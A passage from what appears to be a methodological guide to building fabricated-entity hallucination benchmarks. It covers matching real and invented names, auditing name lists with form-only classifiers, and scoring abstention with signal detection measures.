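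Counts of three-letter sequences are cruder but less risky, since they can hardly store whole names. Ku and Pierrehumbert's score is of this kind, but they calculated it from a vocabulary that included the real test words and excluded the invented ones, which favors the real words. Because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, the effect should be slight except for words with very rare sequences.

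Neither measure would detect that "Delta Air train crash" makes little sense. A small word-level model trained on the scoring names could roughly measure whether the words belong together, but few categories have enough names to train a good one. Testers will probably still need people to rate whether the parts of multi-word names fit together.

Testers can check a matched set for surface cues by using real items that the model has never seen. Nguyen and colleagues prepared an extra 20,000 test pairs in which the real word does not occur in their training data. A model trained on that data cannot recognise those words, so any preference for them must come from their form. Real names coined after a model's training data ends would serve the same purpose.

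### Inverted pairs

In an inverted pair, the invented item is more typical in form than the real one. Ku and Pierrehumbert built 2,000 of these by pairing very low-scoring real words with very high-scoring invented ones, such as "gestalt" (−39.9) with "plation" (−13.2) and "kinetic" (−37.5) with "noment" (−13.3). The tolerance of 2.0 does not apply to these pairs, but the two words in each still have the same number of sounds.

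The researchers trained eight small models on up to 100 million words of text, about as much language as a child encounters by early adolescence. Some read ordinary spelling and others read a stream of speech sounds. A model passed a pair if it gave the real word the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows four of the eight.

| Input and amount of training text | Real word is one token | Real word is several tokens | Inverted pairs |
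|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, 10 million words | 99% | 77% | 50% |
| Speech sounds, 10 million words | 94% | 82% | 51% |
| Spelling, 100 million words | 98% | 81% | 50% |
| Speech sounds, 100 million words | 99% | 80% | 40% |

The first column of results shows why testers should match the number of tokens. The pairs in that column have closely matched sound scores, yet the models are almost always right. Ku and Pierrehumbert attribute this to tokenization, because nearly any model gives a high probability to a single-token word.

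A strategy based on form scores below 50% on inverted pairs because its cue favors the wrong answer. For example, a model that always chose the word with the higher sound score would get every inverted pair wrong. On perfectly matched pairs, the two scores would be equal, so the model would have to guess and would score 50%.

Most models will combine form with some knowledge. Suppose a model knows a share k of the real words, always answers correctly when it knows the word, and otherwise goes by form:

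accuracy on matched pairs = k + (1 − k)/2

accuracy on inverted pairs = k

A model that knows 40% of the words would score 70% on matched pairs and 40% on inverted ones. A model that scores 50% on inverted pairs could therefore know half the words and be fooled by all the others, rather than be guessing.

The largest speech-sound model in the table does worse than this formula predicts. Its 80% on ordinary pairs implies that it recognizes 60% of the words, but it scored only 40% on inverted pairs. It may have followed strong cues from form even for some words it recognizes. The inverted pairs also use different real words, such as "gestalt", which may be rarer in the conversation and stories that make up most of its training data. The results for spelling are harder to interpret, because Ku and Pierrehumbert chose the pairs by sound, and a word with unusual sounds can have fairly ordinary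 spelling.

A tester could build inverted pairs, in which the real name sounds stranger than the invented one, by matching Vanuatu with an invented country whose name has a common ending such as "-land". These pairs should form a separate test set, because a probe trained on them could learn that the stranger name is the real one.

### Checking that invented names are unused

Jung and Gonen rejected the 28% of their candidate names that already appeared in Dolma, a very large public collection of documents. Their search tool is case-sensitive, so they tried four versions of every name: as generated, with each word capitalised, with only the first letter capitalised, and all in lower case.

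Of the rejected names, 5,549 appeared more than 1,000 times and 3,402 appeared only once. A name that occurs once in such a large collection could easily have been missing from it, so some names in use must have passed the check. Ecologists have a standard formula for the minimum number of species a survey missed, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Jung and Gonen found 1,895 names exactly twice, so the formula gives a minimum of about 3,050 missed names, or 3.9% of the 78,572 that passed. This estimate is rough, because the formula assumes independent sightings and text is copied between web pages.

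A later check gave a similar figure. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the 2,260 names in their two smaller test sets, and it classified 104 (4.6%) as real. The search failed or returned nothing for another 150. Some of the 104 may not exist, since the same model had classified about 7% of these names as real when it answered without searching. Testers should open the pages in the search results before removing a name.

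Exact searches also miss variants, such as a name with a space added or a different word ending. Jung and Gonen asked Gemini for variants of the same 2,260 names and found that 156 names (6.9%) had at least one variant in Dolma. They inspected 42 of these and judged that 13 of the variants differed in meaning from the original name, as with "vibration coefficients" and "vibratory coefficients". If that proportion holds for the rest, about 5% of the 2,260 names were variants of something already in use.

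Removing the names flagged by either check changed the hallucination rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for any combination of model, question type and test set. Mislabelled names matter more when testers compare good detectors. If 5% of the "invented" names are real and a perfect detector treats them as real, it will rank them above the other real names only half the time. Its AUROC will be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, so a difference between 0.97 and 0.98 would mean little.

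For categories with an official register, such as software packages or species, the register is a better place to look up names than general web text. A search of Dolma is most informative for OLMo-7B, which was trained on the same version of the collection. The search then covers the text the model learned from, apart from any later training data.

### How the checks distort the list

An existence check removes ordinary-looking names more often than odd-looking ones, because ordinary combinations are more likely to be in use. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidates look ordinary and 500 look odd, and that 50% of the ordinary ones and 6% of the odd ones exist. The check removes 280 names, or 28%, which is close to Jung and Gonen's rejection rate. Of the 720 that remain, 470 look odd, so the share of odd-looking names rises from 50% to 65%.

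Ku and Pierrehumbert discarded any invented word that sounded like a real one, and typical-sounding candidates failed this filter considerably more often. They discarded 3,244 candidates to obtain 2,000 for the inverted pairs, which needed highly typical invented words, and 2,012 to obtain 2,129 for the ordinary pairs.

Pairing names after the check corrects the distortion on every feature the tester measures, because an odd-looking name will have no close match. It cannot correct for unmeasured features. For example, the check removes word combinations that people have found a use for, so the remaining ones may seem slightly pointless, even when their spelling and length match those of real names.

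### Names of people

Invented personal names are especially likely to belong to a real person. Suppose one person in 500 has a certain first name and one in 20,000 has a certain surname. If the two are independent, a country of 60 million will contain about six people with both. Most of them will rarely be mentioned in public text, so a search will not find them. A model that invents a criminal record for such a name is making false claims about real people.

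Jung and Gonen removed human names from one of their sources for privacy. Testers who need names of people can add a description to each, such as a profession, a country and a century. The test then depends on whether anyone with that name fits the description, which is easier to check than whether anyone has the name. Real names need descriptions of the same kind, or the description itself becomes a cue.

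### Names that come into use later

An invented name can pass every check and later come into use. As *Signal in Noise* (2022) points out, "cyberspace" was once a pseudoword. Jung and Gonen searched a version of Dolma that ends in 2023, so they could not find names coined later, and newer models may have been trained on text that uses those names. Invented names for software packages are particularly at risk, because anyone can register a package under a name they find in a published benchmark.

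Publication can also make an invented thing familiar to models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024, they described it in two blog posts and two preprints, at least one of which stated that the entire paper was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some scientists cited the preprints. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, so a model can describe it accurately and has no reason to abstain.

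A list of invented names in a benchmark's data files would probably attract less attention than bixonimania, which the team wanted to spread, but publishing the list can still distort later results in either direction. A model may learn that everything on the list is invented, which lowers its hallucination rate without making it better at recognising other invented names. Or it may learn the names without that label and treat them as real.

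The best remedy is to generate new names for each round of testing. Jung and Gonen designed their program partly for this purpose. Testers can publish the program and the matching rules while keeping the current names private. For each new list, they need to check against recent text which names exist, and pair the real and invented names again. Two lists will rarely be equally difficult, so testers should also run a few older models on both. If the older models' scores change, the lists differ in difficulty.

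New names from an old program may still be too easy to recognize as invented. A model trained on thousands of published blends like "entermolecule" could learn to reject blends it has never seen. Testers therefore need to change the names and, from time to time, the way they invent them.

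## Checking the names with classifiers that have no knowledge of them

Matching removes only the differences a tester thought to measure. Two lists of towns can match on length, tokens and letter scores even though far more of the invented names end in "-by". Testers can look for the remaining differences with a form-only classifier, which learns from the wording and labels of some of the names, then predicts the labels of the rest. If it beats chance without any information about which towns exist, the wording contains a cue to the labels that a language model or a detector could also exploit.

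The audit needs only the list, so a tester can run it, fix the names and run it again before querying any model.

### Guessing from the nearest neighbours

In 2011, Emmanuel Keuleers and Marc Brysbaert, the psychologists who built Wuggy, published an audit of this kind for lexical decision experiments, called LD1NN ("1NN" stands for "one nearest neighbour"). It imitates a participant who knows no words and can remember only the earlier strings in the experiment and whether each was a word.

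Keuleers describes the procedure in *ldknn*, the documentation for his software. For each new string, the program computes the edit distance to every earlier string and selects those at the smallest distance. The share of words among them is the predicted probability that the new string is a word. A logistic regression then tests how well these probabilities predict the true labels.

The regression produces an odds ratio, which is the odds that a string is a word when its nearest neighbours are all words, divided by the odds when they are all invented. A ratio of 1 means the neighbours don't help predict whether a string is a word. A ratio above 1 means strings tend to resemble their own kind, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to resemble the other kind.

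Here is the calculation for six strings, three of them words, in the order a participant might see them.

| String | Label | Nearest earlier strings | Edit distance | Predicted probability of a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | word | none | – | 0.5 |
| misk | invented | milk | 1 | 1 |
| silk | word | milk | 1 | 1 |
| risk | word | misk | 1 | 0 |
| gilk | invented | milk, silk | 1 | 1 |
| mirl | invented | milk, misk | 2 | 0.5 |

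"Milk" gets 0.5 because it has no predecessors, and "mirl" gets 0.5 because it is equally close to a word and an invented string. The predictions average 0.5 for the words and 0.83 for the invented strings, the reverse of what they should be, and the regression gives an odds ratio of about 0.06. With only six strings, a ratio this extreme could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.3).

A plausible cause of the reversal is that an invented string that differs from a word by one letter has that word as a close neighbour. As with "malk", a model can still use a reversed cue to tell invented strings from real words.

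The same thing happened on a large scale in the English Lexicon Project, whose nonwords were made by changing a letter or two in real words. *Does richness lose its luster?* (Hargreaves and Pexman, 2012) reports Keuleers and Brysbaert's finding that the algorithm was biased towards "word" for the project's nonwords and towards "nonword" for its words. The predicted bias was also associated with slower human responses, which suggests that people pick up such patterns unintentionally. Using nonwords from Wuggy, which are less similar to the words, reduced the problem.

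*SPALEX* (Aguasvivas, Carreiras and colleagues, 2018) reports that the odds in earlier large studies ranged from 0.34 to 4.1. The odds in its own experiment, which used Spanish words and Wuggy nonwords, averaged 2.6. Aguasvivas and colleagues accepted this because it fell within the earlier range, but that range only shows how biased the other experiments were. The figure is also hard to interpret because each participant saw 70 words and 30 nonwords. The paper describes odds of 3 as meaning that the algorithm is three times as likely to choose "word" as "nonword", and on that description the proportions alone would produce odds of about 2.3. Using equal numbers of real and invented items avoids this ambiguity.

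The order of the list also matters. If all the words came first, each word would have only other words as neighbours, and the algorithm could report a bias in a list that has none. Keuleers's worked example shuffles the strings before the analysis. A benchmark usually puts each question to the model separately, so it has no natural order. A tester can shuffle the names many times and average the results, or compare each name with all the others at once.

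With a short list, LD1NN can detect only a very large bias. An example in the documentation for Wuggy's Python version runs it on ten words and ten pseudowords and gets an odds ratio of 1.08 with a p-value of 0.87. The documentation warns that the sample is too small for a significant result. With 20 strings, the odds ratio would have to be above about 6 or below about one sixth to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the large studies had a bias that big.

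According to the same documentation, users should include in the word list every word from which they derived a pseudoword. This would be a mistake in a fabricated-entity test because it would put each invented name beside its original, which could produce the reversed bias. Leaving the source names out of the test removes much of that bias.

### Classifiers for whole names

Edit distance works less well on names of several words. The nearest neighbour of "Battle for Wagner" will probably be another "Battle for" name, whatever its last word is, so LD1NN mostly detects shared frames and similar lengths. Testers can use other classifiers to detect other cues.

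| What the classifier reads | A cue it could find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of letters, words, tokens, capitals and digits | A lowercase first letter | Most of the spelling, and all of the meaning |
| Short letter sequences | A favourite part, such as "secure" | Words that make no sense together |
| A vector from a small sentence encoder | The "train" in "Delta Air train crash" | Details the encoder discards, often including capitals |

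Simple counts can be enough for a classifier to separate two classes of text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, audited ten collections of scientific writing that researchers use to test whether a program can tell human from machine authorship. They gave a logistic regression 27 features, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks, but no information about which words a document contained. It scored between 0.83 and 0.997 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights both classes equally and has a maximum of 1.

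In one collection of abstracts, the rule "human if the text contains a double space" was right 99% of the time. By accident, the human abstracts had kept the spacing and line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long, while most of the machine-written ones were unbroken blocks. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting, the score on that collection fell from 0.997 to 0.73, so the other features still carried some information. They also scored each feature separately, which is worth copying because it shows which processing step needs repair.

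A logistic regression on counts can learn that longer names are more likely to be fake, but not that names of 18 to 22 letters are. It will therefore miss invented names whose lengths have the right average but vary too little. A decision tree would find this cue, and running both classifiers takes almost no compute.

Classifiers that use letter sequences catch much more. A common approach is to count every sequence of two to five characters in a name and fit a regression that gives each sequence a weight. A list of 400 names contains thousands of different sequences, most of which occur once or twice, so the classifier can easily memorise its training names. The tester therefore has to score it on names that were not used in training, and choose those names carefully.

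Kelswich and Kelpton, for example, both take their first syllable from Kelso. If Kelswich is among the training names and Kelpton among the test names, the classifier can identify Kelpton as fake just by having learned that "Kel" was fake. To find out whether the invented names share a more general flaw, the tester has to keep all names from one source on the same side of the split. This is harder when every name has two sources. Kelpton also draws on Repton, which may have supplied other names, and those would have to stay on the same side too. The easiest solution is to divide the source names into, say, five groups before generating anything and to combine parts only within a group. The names from each group then serve once as the test set.

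Matched pairs should also stay together when the names are split into training and test sets. Wetherby and the fabricated Selderby share their last four letters, so a classifier trained on Wetherby as a real name will tend to label Selderby real. This lowers the classifier's score and can hide a genuine cue.

An ordinary random split is still worth running because it shows whether a probe could rely on surface cues shared by the training and test names. If "Kel" occurs only in invented names, a probe trained on half of the list can use it to identify invented names in the other half, as the classifier did. Anyone reporting a probe's score should therefore train and test the form-only classifier on the same names as the probe.

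### Why a pretrained encoder is not free of knowledge

A sentence encoder is a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A tester can train a simple classifier on these numbers. Unlike letter counts, the numbers may reflect that "train" is an odd word to follow "Delta Air".

The encoder can do this because its training text includes mentions of real festivals, diseases and towns. A high score could mean that the invented names look wrong, or that the encoder has stored something about the real ones. An encoder this small is unlikely to have stored much, but it wouldn't need much to separate famous names from invented ones.

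To check whether the encoder is relying on stored knowledge of the names or on their form, a tester can score it on real names that came into use after its training ended. If it still separates these from the invented names, it must be relying on form. The tester can also check whether it does better on real names that appear often in text, which would suggest stored knowledge. This evidence is weaker because common names may also look more ordinary. These checks are needed only if the encoder scores well. If it scores at chance despite whatever it has stored, that is stronger evidence that the list lacks surface cues than a chance score from a classifier that uses simple counts.

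Token counts are slightly contaminated in the same way, because a tokenizer tends to keep famous names such as "York" as single tokens. A letter-sequence classifier that learns only from the training names avoids this problem.

### How far from 0.5 is far enough

A classifier with nothing to go on will rarely score exactly 0.5. For m real and n invented names, the standard error of the AUROC at chance is

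SE = √[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

With 200 names of each kind, this is √(401 / 480,000), or about 0.029. Chance will produce scores between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time, so a tester cannot tell a score of 0.55 from chance. That score doesn't show that the list is clean, either. The last column below gives the true AUROC at which the audit would detect a cue four times out of five.

| Names of each kind | Standard error | Range expected by chance | Cue the audit would usually detect |
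|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.53 |

Galeone and colleagues compared refusals on two lists of 30 questions each, fewer than the smallest set in the table. Even with 50 names of each kind, a form-only score of 0.60 is unremarkable, and calling it "near chance" would be correct but uninformative.

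The formula assumes that the names are independent and that the tester fixed the classifier in advance. Neither is quite true when invented names share sources and the tester trains a new classifier for each split. Shuffling the labels is more reliable. For each of perhaps 1,000 runs, the tester randomly swaps the labels within each matched pair and repeats all the training and testing. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled runs that score at least as far from 0.5 as the real run. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the labels 30 times in their study of hallucination detectors. That is enough to check that the average shuffled score is about 0.5, but the smallest p-value 30 shuffles can give is 1/31, or about 3%.

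Running many audits also raises the risk of false alarms. If a tester checks 20 independent features that carry no information, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. A tester who deletes names until every feature passes may therefore be reacting to chance differences, and should confirm any suspicious feature on a fresh batch from the same generator.

The AUROC also tends to miss cues that are rare but perfectly reliable. Suppose 20 of 200 invented names begin with a lowercase letter and none of the real ones do. A classifier using this cue can rank those 20 correctly but has to guess about the other 180, so its AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is within the range expected by chance. Yet a 20-to-0 split would occur by chance only about once in a million times. Testers should therefore check individual features as well as the overall score.

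A null result rules out only the cues that the classifier could use and had enough examples to learn. A letter-sequence classifier can score at chance (0.50) even when the names combine words that don't belong together. Planting a cue, for instance by giving a third of the invented names the same ending, is one way to test what an audit can detect. If the score doesn't change, the original null result is only weak evidence that the names contain no cues.

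### Two audits of hallucination detection

Two studies have applied the same reasoning to hallucination detection more broadly. Both use classifiers to try to separate right answers from wrong ones, and neither tests fabricated entities.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, asked Llama 3 8B factual questions and trained classifiers to predict which ones it would get wrong. One was a probe on Llama's activations just before it answered. Another used only the question's text, encoded by the 22.7-million-parameter model sBERT, and had no access to Llama. On ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 and the question-only classifier reached 0.83.

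The domain of a question explains much of this. Llama answered most questions correctly in some of ParaRel's domains and few in others, so a classifier could do well by recognising the domain. Faulty answer keys can add to the effect. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the correct answer "mathematics" counts as an error, and a classifier can learn that answers to this type of question are often marked wrong.

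Seo and colleagues then split the data so that the test questions came from domains absent from training. For Mintaka, another collection, they also removed the two-choice questions, since guessing gets half of those right. The questions in Explain require longer answers.

| Questions | Question-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original split | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.58 | 0.70 |
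| Mintaka, original split | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, new domains, no two-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain, original split | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The probe's score on ParaRel also fell sharply, though less than the question-only classifier's, which suggests that the probe had relied partly on the domain. Seo and colleagues also tested a much simpler signal, using only Llama's confidence in the first token when told to answer in one word. It held up better, with an AUROC of 0.73 on the new ParaRel domains.

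They assume, but did not test, that sBERT is too small to hold much relevant knowledge. An encoder that could tell famous subjects from obscure ones would also predict Llama's errors. But that ability should carry over to new domains, so the fall to 0.58 suggests it contributed little.

Their way of combining the two scores is less convincing. They subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This difference is 0.06 on the original ParaRel split and 0.13 on the new domains. But gains in AUROC don't simply add, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. Suppose the question alone gives 0.83 and the model's own knowledge alone would give 0.75. Adding their gains over chance predicts a combined score of 1.08. When the question alone already scores high, the model's knowledge can raise the score only a little, so a small difference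 does not prove that the probe does not use that knowledge. It is better to remove the cue from the list than to subtract its effect afterwards.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only score of 0.98 on HaluEval is a different sort of control. It depends on the answer key, so nobody could use it to audit a list of names, but it shows that a high score may have little to do with the model's internal state. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval when the prompt contained the answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The text-only score was 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

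The paper gives two conflicting values for HaluBench, where models answered freely, about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another. The conflict matters because HaluBench is the best evidence that some probes work without such cues. If 0.77 is right, the probes that reached 0.91 there had some help from the wording.

The scores in these studies do not transfer to invented names, but the method does, including the need to test on new groups. Seo and colleagues also criticise SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, because its labels are the same for every model, so a careful reader can recognise an unanswerable question such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" without using any factual knowledge. The labels in a fabricated-entity test are also the same for every model, so the criticism applies there too if the name alone is enough to assign the label, which a form-only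 classifier can check.

Even when the classifier finds a cue, a given detector may not have used it. On Hussain and Kantarcioglu's legal questions, 21 of their 22 detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.64, despite a text-only score of 0.89. Voznyuk and Grabovoy had a similar result with DeBERTa, a language model they trained to recognise machine-written abstracts, which scored about 0.8 on collections where their 27 features scored 0.95 or more. They point out that some tokenizers, including the type DeBERTa uses, discard extra spaces and line breaks, so the strongest cue never reached the model.

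To find out whether a detector uses a cue, a tester has to change that cue and nothing else. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones without changing any words. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the machine style. On the three arXiv collections, the human formatting reversed 42% to 58% more of one popular detector's correct decisions than the control did, while the average score of another detector, RADAR, hardly changed. A tester can test names the same way by correcting the stray capital in "Ava Tropical depression" and checking whether the detector's score changes.

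## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

The wording of the questions can change a hallucination rate as much as the invented names do. Jung and Gonen asked about each invented concept in four basic ways. For an event, they asked whether it really happened, what it was about, when it took place and where. The table gives the average rates for the six core models on the full benchmark.

| Question about the invented concept | Hallucination rate |
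|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16.2% |
| When did it happen or first appear? | 22.0% |
| Where did it happen or start? | 28.7% |
| What does it mean, or what is it? | 33.4% |

Only the first question leaves open whether the thing exists. The others take it for granted, so a model has to go against the wording to abstain. This can't fully explain the differences, because a question about a date presupposes existence as much as one about a meaning does. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning also leaves more room for a plausible answer. The two parts of "hemophilia lymphoma", for example, suggest a meaning but not a date. Llama 3.1 8B reversed the usual order, fabricating on 10% of existence questions and 1.4% of date questions.

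The gap is widest for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At its low reasoning setting, it fabricated on 4% of questions about whether an invented term exists and on 73% of questions about where the term came from. Someone who tested it only with existence questions would think it almost never fabricates. Users rarely begin by asking whether something exists, so the other questions are a better guide to ordinary use.

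Instructions placed before the question also matter. Lu and colleagues ran SyntHal, their set of 3,000 questions about invented subjects, under three conditions. They told the model to answer with a single short phrase in the first, gave no instruction in the second, and in the third told it to answer only if it knew and otherwise to say "I don't know".

| Model | Short phrase | No instruction | Only if you know |
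|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

Qwen was the worst of the four under the first instruction, level with Mistral under the second, and perfect under the third. An answer limited to a short phrase leaves little room for a caveat, which may explain the high rates in the first column. The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues made this comparison only with invented subjects, and a model that says "I don't know" to everything would also score zero.

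### The relation in the question

The fact a question asks for makes a difference as well. Lu and colleagues found more fabrication for relations that a linear formula describes well. To measure this, they took pairs of real subjects and answers, such as landmarks and their countries, and recorded the model's internal representation of each as a list of numbers. On three quarters of the pairs, they fitted a formula that predicts the answer's representation ô from the subject's representation s:

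ô = Ws + b

The table of weights W and the constants b are the same for every pair in the relation. On the remaining pairs, they calculated how much the formula helped:

linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

Here o is the representation of the true answer. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.62 for a company's chief executive and 0.94 for the country a landmark is in. With such a formula, a model can easily answer "United States" for the invented Tedoso Hall.

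The correlation between linearity and fabrication held after controlling for the length and look of the names, and after removing any single relation. But relations differ in how many answers are possible. There are only seven continents, while a person's father could have almost any name, so a model can guess a continent more easily. Lu and colleagues tried six sets of controls for the variety of answers, and linearity remained a significant predictor with five of them. It was not significant when the only control was the effective number of different answers (p = 0.09). With only 15 relations, it is hard to tell whether linearity or the variety of answers explains the fabrication.

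A list with many questions about countries will produce more fabrication than one with many questions about chief executives. Testers should therefore ask the same questions, in the same proportions, about the real and the invented names, and report the rates for each question separately.

### Why the test needs real names

A model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate on invented names cannot by itself show whether a model can tell them from real ones. Abstention also lowers hallucination rates in tests on real subjects. *KGHaluBench* (2026), whose questions come from a database of facts about real entities, reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave answers consistent with the entity's description 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on nearly a third and Gemma on fewer than 3%.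 Three other models, including GPT-5 Mini, abstained on about half or more of the questions.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the readiness to give a particular response. Psychologists developed it to study how people pick out faint signals. Applied to names, it assumes that every name gets an internal score for how unfamiliar it is, and that the model abstains when the score passes a threshold. Invented names score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure of discrimination, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

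d′ = z(abstention rate on invented names) − z(abstention rate on real names)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Here are two made-up models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on invented names | 90% | 80% |
| Abstains on real names | 60% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 20% |
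| Calculation | 1.28 − 0.25 | 0.84 − (−1.28) |
| d′ | 1.03 | 2.12 |

Model B fabricates twice as often as Model A, but it is much better at telling real names from invented ones. Model A's hallucination rate is low because it abstains on most names, whether real or invented. If we lowered Model B's threshold for abstaining until it abstained on 90% of invented names, as Model A does, it would abstain on only 20% of real ones, a third of Model A's rate.

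A second measure, the criterion c, gives the position of the threshold:

c = −½ [z(abstention rate on invented names) + z(abstention rate on real names)]

Lower values mean a greater readiness to abstain. Model A has a c of −0.77 and Model B of 0.22.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to refusals of unsafe and safe requests, and reports that instructions mainly move the threshold. If that also holds for invented names, the instruction to answer only if you know would reduce fabrication mostly by making models abstain more often on everything. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that a different setting, temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both the threshold and the discrimination. Testers can check whether instructions change discrimination on their own list by running it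 under several instructions and calculating d′ for each.

This check also tests the formula's assumption that scores for real and invented names have the same spread. Real names range from famous to obscure, so their scores probably vary more. If they do, d′ will change with the threshold, and a single value will not describe the model well.

An abstention rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite. To avoid this, the study of system prompts uses a correction from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) that adds 0.5 to the number of abstentions and 1 to the number of questions. With this correction, a perfect model gets a d′ of 4.67 on a test with 50 names of each kind and 5.62 on a test with 200, so near-perfect scores are comparable only between tests of the same size. For models like A and B, the standard error of d′ is about 0.15 with 200 names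 of each kind and 0.3 with 50.

If each real name has an invented partner, testers can also score by pair, giving credit only when the model gets both right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that use software tools, pairing a task the model should complete with a nearly identical one it should decline. A model that always declines scores 0%, and one that acts at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Under this scoring, Model A would get 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% and Model B 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% if each model's two responses within a pair were independent.

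Neither score shows whether a model relies on knowledge or on surface cues. In UnknownBench, GPT-4 refused 65% of unanswerable questions and 12% of answerable ones, which gives a d′ of 1.56, but part of that may be because names like "Eprurg" look invented. A high d′ is evidence of knowledge only if the fabricated names are well matched to the real ones.

### Guessing and overclaiming in people

Vocabulary testers had to deal with the same trade-off. LexTALE does so by averaging the accuracy on words and on nonwords. An older method, the correction for guessing, assumes that people say "yes" to every word they know and guess "yes" to unknown words as often as to pseudowords. The share of words they know is then

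(yes rate on words − yes rate on pseudowords) / (1 − yes rate on pseudowords)

If answering a question counts as "yes", Model A recognises (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 33% of the real names and Model B (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 88%. The models rank in the same order as with d′, and a percentage is easier to interpret. But the formula treats every name as either known or unknown, and it gives a negative result for anyone who says "yes" to pseudowords more often than to words.

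The formula also fails when the invented names look odd. Suppose a model knows 40% of the real names and answers half of the questions about the rest, so it answers 70% overall. If it answers only 20% of the questions about invented names because they look strange, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 62.5% as the share of real names it knows.

Studies of people give mixed evidence on whether the scoring formulas work. Stubbe and Stewart (2012) wrote that empirical research had found little evidence that they do, and proposed estimating the adjustment by regression instead. Zhang, Liu and Ai (2020), in *Pseudowords and guessing in the Yes/No format vocabulary test*, gave 105 students a yes/no test with pseudowords matched to the real words, along with two other tests of the same knowledge. Students who claimed to know more pseudowords also tended to guess more on real words, with a correlation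 above 0.80. The formulas may have done badly in other studies partly because the pseudowords were poorly matched to the real words.

Psychologists have also used invented items to study exaggeration. In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked people in a consumer survey how familiar they were with a list of products and other items, none of which existed. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Over-Claiming Technique* that false claims often rise with true ones, so a count of false claims mixes exaggeration with knowledge. The survey had this weakness, and so does a fabricated-entity test without real names.

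The questionnaire by Paulhus and colleagues has 150 items from ten fields, such as the physical sciences and fine arts, and 30 of them are invented. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The researchers use d′ to measure knowledge and c to measure overclaiming. In a preliminary study of 44 students, the knowledge score correlated at 0.48 with IQ test scores, and the overclaiming score correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Both scores were fairly stable over eight weeks, and people who overclaimed in one field tended to do so in the others.

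A model's threshold may be less stable than a person's, since replacing one instruction with another cut Qwen's hallucination rate from 87% to 0%. But in an experiment with French-speaking learners of Dutch, a stricter instruction also significantly reduced false claims on a yes/no vocabulary test.

### Which real names to compare

The value of d′ depends on which real names the tester chooses. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of invented names, 55% of rare real ones and 10% of common real ones. Its d′ is 1.53 against the common names and 0.13 against the rare ones. The model can separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but it hardly distinguishes rare real names from invented ones.

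Jung and Gonen propose invented concepts as a proxy for rare ones. They compared invented concepts with rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 settings (eight models, four question types and two sets of concepts), abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare concepts and 0.306 with those for common ones.

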